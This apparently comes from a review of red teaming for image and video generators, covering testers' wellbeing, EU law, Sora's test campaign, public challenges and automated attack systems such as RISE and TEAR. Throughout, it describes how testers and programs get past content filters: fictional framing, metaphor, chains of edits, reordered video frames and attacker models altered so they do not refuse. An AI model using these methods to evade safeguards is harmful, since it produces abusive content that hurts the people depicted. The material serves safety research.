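Red teamers look at disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also have to think of ways to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this makes the work harmful in a different way. A tester might spend a morning imagining what a white supremacist would want from an image generator, making the tool produce it and describing the result in detail, then start again. People who take part in something they find immoral may feel guilt or shame that a spectator would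 not.

Some of the evidence comes from war. American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. Asking a program for a violent video is not comparable to killing someone, so this finding can only suggest a mechanism.

Pendse and colleagues discuss a virtual-reality experiment that is closer to red teaming. Participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only through text. People who test image and video tools may therefore face more strain than those who test chatbots, although the experiment measured immediate stress, not lasting illness.

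Red teamers have described nightmares, intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and persistent guilt to researchers and journalists. But these accounts don't show how common such problems are, and testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was still little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming.

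Testers don't share the psychological burden equally. One participant told Ren and colleagues that her company gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague had said that the material affected his sex life. Managers worried about the men's health and considered the women more stable and less likely to leave. Most of the companies in the study provided no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or coped alone.

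OpenAI proposes mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for testers. Testers should give consent before the first session, and it should cover specific kinds of content, because a person who agrees to test "harmful content" may be willing to look at gore but not at sexual violence. They should also be able to refuse a category without losing the rest of the work.

Pendse and colleagues look for further remedies in four jobs that each resemble a different part of red teaming. Actors play cruel people, therapists have to deal with their own part in another person's harm, conflict photographers document suffering, and content moderators see one disturbing item after another. Some actors, for example, follow a fixed routine to step out of a role after a performance, and a tester could end a session in a similar way. Pendse and colleagues also argue that individual coping methods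 are not enough and that employers have to make the work safer.

Automated testing could reduce how many disturbing outputs people have to see, but somebody has to label examples before a program can learn to recognise them. One of Ren and colleagues' participants called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Protection also depends on a tester's status. An employee may have a health plan and a manager to complain to, while volunteers and crowd workers get only what the organisers choose to provide.

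### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on this subject, but its general duty to carry out adversarial testing applies only to some media generators. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or videos from text.

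Many image and video generators could therefore qualify. Speech may count as language, but music isn't on the list, so music generators are less certain to qualify. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, depending on the range of tasks a model can do. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Developers of general-purpose models must, among other things, write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. They must carry out adversarial testing only if the model also poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer above the 10²⁵ threshold can try to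 persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

So an image or video generator could count as a general-purpose model without its developer having any duty under these rules to red team it. A large model that produces text as well as pictures may be more likely to cross the upper threshold, because the law counts all the computation used to train it. The Sora 2 card has no figure for training computation, so readers can't use it to work out which rules would apply.

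These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Google, OpenAI and the image-model developers Black Forest Labs and Bria AI among its signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so an image company's signature doesn't show that the company has to red team its generator.

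The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to evaluate a model before release with current methods, including open-ended testing. Red teaming is one example of a suitable method, so it is not required in every case. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

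The developer also needs qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. They need both expertise in the risk and technical experience of testing models. An actor who knows a lot about voice cloning would probably not qualify alone, but could advise a team that does. The code also lists consultation with affected communities as one option for gathering information.

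For media generators, the choice of risks may matter more than the testing rules. The code names four risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. Large numbers of fake political videos could count as manipulation. Child abuse material and intimate images made without consent appear only among the examples that developers should consider when looking for other systemic risks, and neither list includes copying an artist's style.

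The code gives outside evaluators some protection after release. A developer must give enough of them free access and may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, if they follow certain rules. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days after learning of the findings, and it can't train its models on their tests without permission. These terms would address several of the complaints about secrecy, but they come from the section on monitoring released models and don't guarantee the same freedom to someone testing an unreleased video generator.

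A newer EU ban applies to generators of any size. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce child abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

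The ban can also affect general-purpose tools whose developers never intended them for this use. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it applies to a provider if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. These descriptions concern safeguards, not testing, but a developer can hardly know whether prohibited output is reproducible without trying to reproduce it. In the UK, trying to do so with child abuse material could itself be a crime.

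The UK's offence covering tools for making fake intimate images gives developers a reason to red team but does not require it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for red teaming of powerful models and for companies to share the results, as Singh and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

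## How human testers simulate misuse

Most human red teaming of generative AI is what Singh and colleagues call interactive prompting, in which testers use each output to decide what to try next. The skill is in choosing the next prompt, since anyone can type a forbidden request and read the refusal.

### A testing session

To find out whether a video generator will produce gory violence, a tester might first ask for it directly. If the tool complies, its safeguards have a basic fault, and the tester doesn't need a subtler prompt to expose it. If the tool refuses, the tester asks for a similar scene without the gore. A second refusal suggests that the filter is reacting to a word or a setting rather than to the gore.

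Next, the tester changes the framing, perhaps by moving the same content to a different genre or describing it indirectly. Real users do this too, some to get around the rules and others because they are writing a horror film. The tester keeps track of what the tool refuses, since a pattern may appear only after many attempts. The tester also repeats some requests because the same request can produce different outputs.

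The tester then uses the outputs in further attempts. They may take a clip that is just within the rules and ask for changes, or upload a picture to see what the editing tools do with it. At the end, they write up the sequence, including every edit.

Red-team findings may go unused even when they are well recorded. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) says that red teaming is often a separate, occasional exercise and that its findings rarely enter a lasting set of tests.

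### Failures that take several steps

Most benchmarks for generative AI judge one request and one response at a time, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check*. They therefore miss failures that build up gradually. In a video tool, each edit may be acceptable on its own while the series of edits produces prohibited content. A filter that checks each request in isolation can't detect this.

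Features can also fail in combination. Sora had four editing tools, called storyboards, recut, remix and blend. A user who made three edits in a row could choose from 64 sequences of tools, before deciding what to type or upload. Testers can't try every combination, so they have to guess which ones are likely to cause trouble. One obvious place to look is where content passes from one feature to another, because the first may have a stricter filter than the second.

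Some problems take more than one session to appear. Schwartz and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of red teaming, because an update can create a new weakness or undo an earlier fix.

### What the Sora testers found

In the 2024 Sora red teaming campaign, testers tried to produce sexual content, violence and gore, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, using plain and disguised requests. They uploaded many kinds of images and videos, including some of public figures, and ran real and AI-generated material through the editing tools. They also gave their opinions on bias and on how well Sora worked overall.

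OpenAI reports that testers could weaken the safeguards against sexual content by using certain fictional and professional settings, until the company added more safeguards. Testers also got past parts of the safety system with suggestion and metaphor, because the model could infer a meaning that the request didn't state. After many attempts, they could tell which words tended to cause refusals.

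The testers' most useful finding was that they could produce prohibited content in several steps when single prompts failed. They picked the most worrying output from their earlier attempts and developed it further. A test set of separate prompts, however large, would have missed this failure.

Uploads exposed gaps in both the input and output filters. A user could upload an acceptable picture or video and turn it into erotic, violent or deepfake content. Stricter checks on uploads alone would be a poor solution, because they could block harmless images, such as a photograph of a person on a beach, and inconvenience honest users. The system also has to examine what the edit produces.

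OpenAI didn't say how many of the campaign's more than 15,000 outputs broke the rules, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Even if it had, the rate would be hard to interpret because the safeguards kept changing, and a request that succeeded in September might have failed in November.

The system card describes the kinds of failure the testers found, but it also has no severity ratings and no list of the failures that remained when Sora was released. It says that techniques for bypassing the safeguards "sometimes proved effective", which could mean one attempt in five or one in five hundred.

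The percentages in the card come from OpenAI's internal evaluations. For example, the filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the prohibited cases in a test of about 500 synthetic prompts. About one in nine of the cases it flagged was a false alarm. Neither figure measures how often a determined person could get a fake election video past the filter.

### Adversarial Nibbler

A public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler published far more of its data. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Participants tested the image generators DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Much better models have since replaced all five, so the figures are of historical interest and are weak evidence about current tools.

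The organisers wanted prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful images. An ordinary user can write such a prompt by accident, and a text filter is unlikely to stop it. For each prompt, participants saw up to 12 images in random order, without knowing which model had made each one. They could then submit a harmful image and describe the harm, the method and any group affected. They also rewrote the prompt to describe what the image showed.

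Five raters, from a pool of 14 with safety training, checked each submission. Participants earned points when raters considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and a bonus for variety. An openly violent prompt would therefore score badly even if it produced a violent image.

In all, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-and-image pairs, using about 1,240 different prompts. One enthusiast tried more than 7,000 prompts and contributed about 37% of the submissions. To keep that person's habits from dominating the results, the researchers used only a sample of those submissions in parts of their analysis.

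The researchers used the raters' verdicts to check automatic filters. They counted an image as harmful unless at least three of the five raters called it safe, and by this standard about 70% of the submitted images were harmful. A group of seven commercial image classifiers missed about 14% of the harmful images, or 9.9% of all submissions. Stable Diffusion's safety checker missed 60%, partly because its designers had concentrated on sexual content.

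The commercial classifiers missed fewer than 1% of the harmful images that raters had labelled sexual, but 41% of those labelled violent. A developer who looked only at the overall figure could easily overlook the high miss rate for violent images. These rates apply to images that people had searched for and selected, not to ordinary use.

The text classifiers did worse, missing about two-thirds of the prompts that human raters considered unsafe. The raters often recognised what a carefully worded prompt was meant to produce, even when the classifiers did not flag its wording.

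Participants and raters disagreed most about bias. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 images, but three or more raters applied that label to only three images. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background affects what people recognise as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have been too quick to see bias.

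### Does the tester's identity matter?

People may know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their own group better than outsiders do, which could make them better attackers. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a chatbot. Their 225 red teamers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with it, averaging 16 turns each. A program assigned each tester a rule to get the chatbot to break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a group to target.

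Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. The members made the chatbot break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders. If any broken rule counted, the members succeeded in 41% of attempts and the outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study is not good evidence that members of a group are better at attacking a chatbot on the subject of that group.

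Identity made more difference when people judged the results. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. For hate speech alone, the figures were 50% and 41%. The smaller difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The overall figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

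Members of the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to object to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave another rating, and Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. This is better than a simple majority vote, which would discard the reasons for the disagreement.

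Images produce similar disagreements. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of ratings of 1,000 images and their prompts from the Nibbler challenge. The researchers recruited raters from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and analysed almost 32,000 responses from 637 people. Each image therefore had about 32 ratings, compared with five in the original challenge.

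Women tended to rate the images as more harmful than men did, and Black raters tended to rate them as more harmful than White raters did. These differences were small. If a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman would give the higher score with a probability of 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater, the probability that the Black rater would give the higher score was 57%. For the youngest and oldest age groups, the figure was 50.3%, a difference that is statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice.

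People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement among all the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One woman on a review panel therefore can't represent women in general.

But even a small difference can change the verdict on a borderline image. The researchers simulated safety reviews with panels of five raters. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, since the researchers deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

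The trained raters from the Nibbler challenge and two automatic classifiers missed many bias images that the DIVE raters considered harmful. The researchers had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether those raters missed the images because of their backgrounds or because they had been trained to apply a written policy.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that local knowledge can help attackers as well as judges. No one in Africa entered prompts in the first round of Nibbler. The newer project took a similar challenge to universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. There, 524 people submitted 26,139 examples of failures, compared with 3,025 examples from 104 people in the comparison set from Nibbler.

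The new examples included images that broke religious norms, ignored local customs or contained symbols that people in the region considered ominous. Some Nigerian participants, for instance, objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft. Many prompts also mixed English with local languages, as people in these regions do every day, which tested filters on language their developers may not have planned for.

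However, the participants differed from Nibbler's in more than where they lived. They also attended workshops, received payment or other rewards, and got regular feedback that encouraged them to draw on their own surroundings. Some of the extra variety must be due to that support. Adding a few people from another country to an existing team without it might achieve much less.

### Experts, the public and ordinary users

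Experts are most useful when recognising a failure takes specialist knowledge. In one project that Singh and colleagues describe, state and local election officials helped check five chatbots' answers about elections for bias, accuracy, completeness and harm. The official who sets a registration deadline would notice a wrong date in a plausible answer that would fool most testers.

Professional attackers have different expertise, and what they look for depends on their job. Contractors interviewed by Ren and colleagues described red teaming as a simulated attack to find technical risks, while a risk manager described it as checking for harmful content in advance. A team of contractors might therefore find a clever way to bypass the filters but give little attention to a stereotype that appears without an attack.

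Members of the public can find failures and unexpected uses that experts wouldn't think of, particularly in other languages and cultures. They also need more support than experts do. In Punjab, the PLACES project paid for a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service.

Ordinary users encounter different problems from red teamers because they are not trying to break anything. Weidinger and colleagues compared four sets of chatbot conversations, sampling up to 4,000 from each and sorting them by theme. The first set came from paid crowdworkers who red teamed a model for Anthropic, the second from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, the third from STAR, and the fourth from users who had reported bad behaviour by a chatbot. The table shows the share of each set that fell under some of the main themes.

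| Theme | Crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | STAR | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Creative writing and sexual content | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
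| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |

Advice and recommendations were the most common subject of users' reports, but they made up less than 1% of the 11,626 red-team conversations. The red teamers had good reason to focus on other subjects, since help with a crime usually does more harm than a poor recommendation. But a company that relied only on red teaming would learn very little about the failures its users reported most often.

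STAR's testers produced so many conversations about bias because their instructions told them to, and the DEF CON contest set its participants 21 kinds of vulnerability to find. The table therefore doesn't show that crowdworkers are naturally interested in crime or hackers in passwords. The red-team conversations include failed attacks, so they show what testers tried, whether or not it worked. People who report an image generator may complain about different things, such as ugly hands or a refusal to draw a swimsuit.

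Schwartz and colleagues propose field testing to study normal use before release. Hundreds or thousands of people would use a tool in a protected environment over several days or weeks, while researchers collected logs and survey answers. A program can also simulate many users, but researchers can't learn from it what people do with a video afterwards or how the video affects their work.

Field testing and red teaming can inform each other. If red teamers find a weakness that takes six edits to reach, a field test can show whether anyone reaches it by accident. A field test of a video generator might also show that film-makers repeatedly reword refused requests to get a legitimate scene. They would look much like attackers in the logs, so a company that suspended accounts for repeated rewording would lock out some of its most committed professional users.

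## How automated systems search for failures

A program can automate a human red teamer's trial and error. A language model writes a request, the generator produces an image or video, and a judge, usually another AI model, scores how clearly the output breaks a written rule. The language model then uses the score to write the next request. The program can send thousands of requests, and people may only need to review the high-scoring outputs.

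*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) adjusted its judge's criteria to give partial successes intermediate scores, so that the program could learn when it was getting closer to breaking a rule. Suppose the rule forbids graphic violence. The generator blocks the first request, which scores 0. The second request produces a battlefield with no wounds and scores 0.2, and the third produces one with a little blood and scores 0.5. A judge that only answered yes or no would count all three as failed attempts.

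Many of these systems need no access to the generator's inner workings. They send requests and receive outputs as a customer would, so both outsiders and developers can run them. However, the AI models used to write requests or judge outputs may refuse to help. RISE writes its requests with a public language model modified to stop it refusing. Some candidate judges also refused, including GPT-4.1, which would not score 242 of 582 test images.

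The search also exploits the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags beach photographs as nudity, the program will learn to produce beach photographs, and its success rate will rise without any real violations.

### Changing prompts and training attackers

The simplest design starts with an existing prompt and keeps changing it. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a harmless prompt and has a language model add words to the end, a piece at a time. At each step the program tries several additions, generates images, keeps the few most promising versions and continues from those. This is slow because each search finds an ending for only one prompt, and the program has to start again for the next.

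AutoPrompt therefore combines this search with training an attacking model. It alternates between searching for successful endings and training the language model on them. Afterwards, the model can write an ending for a new prompt without a search, nearly a thousand times faster than earlier methods.

The researchers tested AutoPrompt on prompts that had failed on their own. Against an image model altered to stop it generating nudity, 61.5% of the new prompts succeeded, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier method. But a fixed phrase that the researchers wrote themselves succeeded 32% of the time without any learning. AutoPrompt did worse than an earlier method in some of the other tests. Most of its targets were open models, which are easier to attack than a commercial product with several filters.

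Training only works if there are enough successes to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues showed this with an open image model and a filter of adjustable strictness. With a lenient filter, 1,444 calls to the generator produced 51 images that the judge counted as violations, or about one in 28. With a strict filter, 1,550 calls produced three (about one in 517), far too few to train a language model on.

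Two attacking models trained against the lenient filter produced violations in 8.3% and 13.0% of images under that filter, but in none under the strict one. The image model was the same in both cases, so the attackers had apparently learned little beyond how to get past a weak filter.

A third trained system, RPG-RT, can begin without any successes, but its prompts stayed close to the human-written ones it started from. Prompts from the same starting point had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means practically identical, compared with 0.54 for RISE. RPG-RT had no successes when the researchers gave it simpler starting prompts. The developers of a competing method made these comparisons and had to rebuild one of the older systems from its published description, so the original versions might have done somewhat better.

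### How RISE evolves strategies

RISE searches for strategies, which are general written instructions for composing requests. It combines a strategy with a scenario, a short description of what the picture should contain. One strategy can produce many different requests, so the program can learn from a rare success even if most of the strategy's requests fail.

The search resembles breeding. RISE keeps 16 separate populations of strategies, called islands. At each step it picks a parent strategy from an island and asks the language model to rewrite it in the light of recent scores and the judge's reasons. A strategy's chance of being the parent is proportional to this weight:

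weight = σ(10 × (F − median F)) ÷ (1 + n)

Here F is the strategy's fitness (its score in the search), n is the number of times it has been a parent, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A strategy that is 0.1 above the median and has been a parent twice has a weight of about 0.24. An unused strategy exactly at the median has a weight of 0.5, so RISE is about twice as likely to choose it. The formula favours high-scoring strategies but keeps the search from returning to the same one too often.

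RISE first screens each new strategy with one request per scenario and three images per request. It drops any strategy that scores more than 0.05 below its parent and tests the rest more thoroughly. Every ten steps, each island sends a strategy to another island, but never its best one, because copies of it could soon take over every island. The islands also share notes on what has worked and what has failed.

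A request's score is the highest score among its three images, and a strategy's fitness is the average of its three best requests. This favors strategies that sometimes produce violations over those that never do. Suppose a cautious strategy makes twelve requests, which all produce tame pictures that score 0.2. A bolder strategy has nine requests blocked, which score 0, and three that produce violations and score 0.7. The cautious strategy has the higher average over all twelve requests (0.2 against 0.175), but the bolder one has the higher fitness (0.7 against 0.2), so the search continues from it.

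However, this method also rewards luck, because outputs vary between attempts. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on a video generator. It appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time on the random draws used to pick its winners, but only 7.5% of the time on new draws. RISE's three images per request reduce this problem but don't remove it.

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran ablations on their own test system with the strict filter. The two reference rates differ because they come from separate batches of runs.

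| Change to RISE | Success rate after the change | Reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average all requests instead of the best few | 0.92% | 2.87% |
| Give the program the rule but no scenarios | 0.20% | 2.87% |
| Stop islands exchanging strategies | 0.56% | 2.87% |
| Update the shared notes every three steps instead of seven | 2.06% | 2.87% |
| Evolve individual prompts instead of strategies | 0.9% | 3.67% |
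| Start from a minimal instruction, with no guidance on rewriting strategies | 0.3% | 3.67% |

The comparison between evolving prompts and evolving strategies is the best evidence for RISE's main idea. Evolving prompts with the same search cut the success rate by about three-quarters and produced much less varied prompts. The change to the shared notes may make no real difference, because two longer runs of the full system with identical settings gave 4.58% and 5.57%, a bigger gap than the one in the table.

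The last row shows how much RISE depends on people. Without the researchers' starting strategy and their advice on how to vary it, RISE found almost nothing, yet the researchers describe the criteria and a few scenarios as the only human input.

A standard run allows 2,500 calls to the generator for exploration. Each request takes three calls, so the run can make 833 requests, or about 52 per island. Screening a strategy takes at least three requests, so each island can try at most 17 strategies, and fewer if some go on to fuller testing.

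RISE then stops rewriting and reuses its five best strategies for another 1,500 calls, or 500 requests. It gives more requests to strategies that keep scoring well, occasionally returns to the others, and writes new scenarios as it goes. In the main tests on three commercial generators, this phase succeeded more often than exploration, and human reviewers confirmed violations for up to 13% of requests.

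The two phases together use 4,000 calls to test 1,333 requests for one category of harm on one generator. A developer with ten categories would need 40,000 calls, and the judge would have to score every image returned. A large company can afford this when testing its own image model, but video costs more to generate.

A strategy is more useful to developers than a list of successful prompts, because engineers can block every prompt on a list without fixing the underlying weakness. Running the strategy again after a repair generates new requests, which show whether the repair works more generally.

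### What video adds

A video can be harmful even if each frame is harmless. Suppose the first frame shows two people at the top of a staircase, the next shows one reaching out an arm, and the last shows the other lying at the bottom. The frames suggest a push in that order, but in reverse they could show someone helping a person who has fallen.

Many filters score frames separately and block the video if the highest score is above a limit. Such a filter can't distinguish the two versions if it checks every frame, because reordering the frames doesn't change the highest score.

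Cao and colleagues tested whether people notice harm that a frame-by-frame filter misses. They used 61 videos that had passed such a filter but that an AI judge considered harmful. Five groups of 22 people each saw the videos in a different form. Those who watched them normally would have blocked 70.6% of them, compared with 16.0% for those who saw the frames in random order and 12.9% for those who saw the videos backwards. The figure for harmless comparison videos was about 5%.

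Some failures of this kind come from unchecked frames rather than the order of the frames. The filter checked only eight of the 97 frames in each video. Of 107 apparently harmful videos that it let through, 35 contained an unsafe frame that it hadn't checked. Checking every frame would have caught those 35, but not the other 72, in which every frame passed.

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacking language model trained to look for harm that develops over time. The model first learned from pairs of requests, one openly harmful and the other harmless in wording but able to produce a harmful video. It then practised on a real video generator and received two rewards. One was for text that looked safe and resembled the researchers' examples, and the other was for a coherent video that matched the meaning of the openly harmful request. The second reward makes the method suitable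 for video because it depends on what happens over the whole clip.

After TEAR's trained model writes a new request, another AI model revises it based on the resulting video and the judges' comments. Success rates rose from 57% to 71%, depending on the generator, to between 83% and 95% after eight rounds of revision. Some of TEAR's success therefore comes from repeated attempts, each of which requires generating another video.

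In the main test, TEAR started from 390 harmful requests in six categories. It succeeded with 82.3% of them on one open video generator and 80.5% on another, compared with about 57% for the best earlier method, which was designed for still images. On the first generator, 61 of the 65 violent requests succeeded, but only 29 of the 65 pornographic ones did. Requests developed for one generator also worked on others an average of 76.4% of the time, so generators from several companies may share the same weakness.

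However, these figures don't measure how often harmless frames added up to a harmful video, because the AI judge that decided whether each video was harmful could also count one with a single plainly violent frame as a success. Cao and colleagues separated the two cases, and their results raise doubts about how much an automated search adds. For harmful actions that unfold in stages, unaltered prompts from a public test set got a harmful video past the filter for 32.7% of 52 targets. Their search did so for 44.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When a filter ignores the order of frames, a developer may learn more from trying plain requests and watching the videos than from building a better automated search.

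### Simulated people

Most automated systems vary the type of harm and the style of attack, but not who is asking. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added simulated people to an existing system, RainbowPlus. They tested only language models, so their results may not apply to image or video generators.

RainbowPlus rewrites a harmful request for different combinations of risk and attack style. PersonaTeaming also gives the rewriting model a persona, a short description of a person with a job, a background and habits. The researchers wrote personas for two expert attackers (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two everyday users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In another version, the program invents a persona for each request, scores how well it suits the request, and keeps it if it scores at least as high as the current one.

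The table gives averages across six language models. A higher variety score means that the requests had fewer words in common.

| Persona | Success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
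| Invented everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas made attacks more successful, while the two fixed everyday-user personas did slightly worse than no persona. Invented everyday-user personas produced the most varied requests. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks stronger and that details of daily life make them more varied. This is plausible, but the two kinds of persona differed in many ways, and the study had only two fixed examples of each. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, judged the results and served as one of the six targets.

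The researchers then built an interface in which people could write their own personas, and tried it with 11 people who evaluate or red team AI for a living. The participants spent about ten minutes rewriting requests by hand, ten using fixed categories of risk and attack, and thirty using personas. They all said some of the requests surprised them, even though they had written the personas themselves. Several used the program's suggestions to find new ideas when they were stuck, without following them closely.

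People who spent more effort editing the program's requests tended to have more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer. With 11 participants, this is only weak evidence that persistence helps. The study can't show that personas work better than the other methods, because everyone used them last, after practising, and for three times as long.

Participants were more willing to pursue harmful ideas through a fictional character than through a persona based on themselves. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." This distance may protect testers' wellbeing, but it may also make their requests less like those of real users.

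Giving an automated attacker the persona of a storyboard artist could help in a small way. The program might then ask for character sheets, camera moves or a series of matching shots, which a general attacker might never try. These requests could expose faults in features that professionals use heavily, and a developer could run the tests before it had permission to show the tool to outsiders.

But in PersonaTeaming the persona changes only the requests, while the judge and its rules stay the same. In Weidinger and colleagues' chatbot study, people's identity had little effect on how well they attacked but more on how they judged the results. A simulated artist therefore helps with writing requests, where a real artist's background may matter less. It wouldn't help a judge notice that a picture copies the way a particular illustrator draws hands.

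A developer could give the judge a persona too, but would then need real artists to check whether its verdicts resembled theirs. The language model's information about artists comes from its training data, which probably contains much more about famous painters than about illustrators with a few hundred followers. One participant in the PersonaTeaming study said most of the generated requests sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical, and recommend that members of the relevant community review or help write them when the stakes are high.

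A simulated artist also can't consent to the use of a face or voice, or report losing clients. A company can use it to come up with questions for real artists, but shouldn't count its answers as consultation.

### Harms without a criterion

People still do part of the work in an automated search. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote the criteria, revised them when the program found loopholes, and labelled about 1,300 images to check the results. The legal limits on testing for child abuse material also apply to automated searches.

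The program's most serious limitation is that it looks only for harms that somebody has described. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the description matters. Its review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods found that the instructions varied widely. The researchers then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five language models, using 45 versions of the instructions and the same attacking model throughout.

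Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the safety of the model. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms the exercise did not prescribe.

A scoring loop makes this problem worse, because an output that breaks no written rule gets a low score and the program moves away from the prompts that produced it. When GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated a user's voice, a human tester could recognise that something was wrong. A program searching for violent speech would have scored the same recording at zero and tried something else. Similarly, a program that checked images only for nudity and gore would give a low score to a picture that closely imitated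 a living illustrator's work.

Developers can reduce this risk by asking people to review a random sample of the low-scoring outputs. The reviewers should include illustrators, voice actors and others who might recognise a harm that the criteria left out.

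## How a successful attack is counted

Developers and researchers often sum up a red-teaming campaign in one percentage, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produced a violation ÷ all attempts

Testers have to decide what counts as one attempt, and a judge has to decide which outputs are violations. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because these decisions differed between the rates being compared.

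### Images, prompts and series of attempts

Suppose a tester sends ten prompts to an image generator and gets three images for each. Four of the 30 images break the rules, three from one prompt and one from another. The success rate is 13% if each image counts as an attempt, 20% if each prompt does, and 100% if the whole session does. All three figures are correct, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states what counts as an attempt.

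Researchers sometimes compare success rates counted in different units, such as prompts and images. RPG-RT, one of the trained attackers that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested against their own system, RISE, sent 30 queries to DALL·E 3 for each of 33 starting prompts. According to NudeNet, an older nudity detector, it succeeded with 17 of the 33 prompts, or 52%. A stricter judge counted only three images as successes, which the researchers report as 0.3% of 990 queries. Those three images came from at most three prompts, so the stricter rate per prompt was between 3% and 9%. The drop from 52% is still large, but much smaller than the 0.3% figure suggests.

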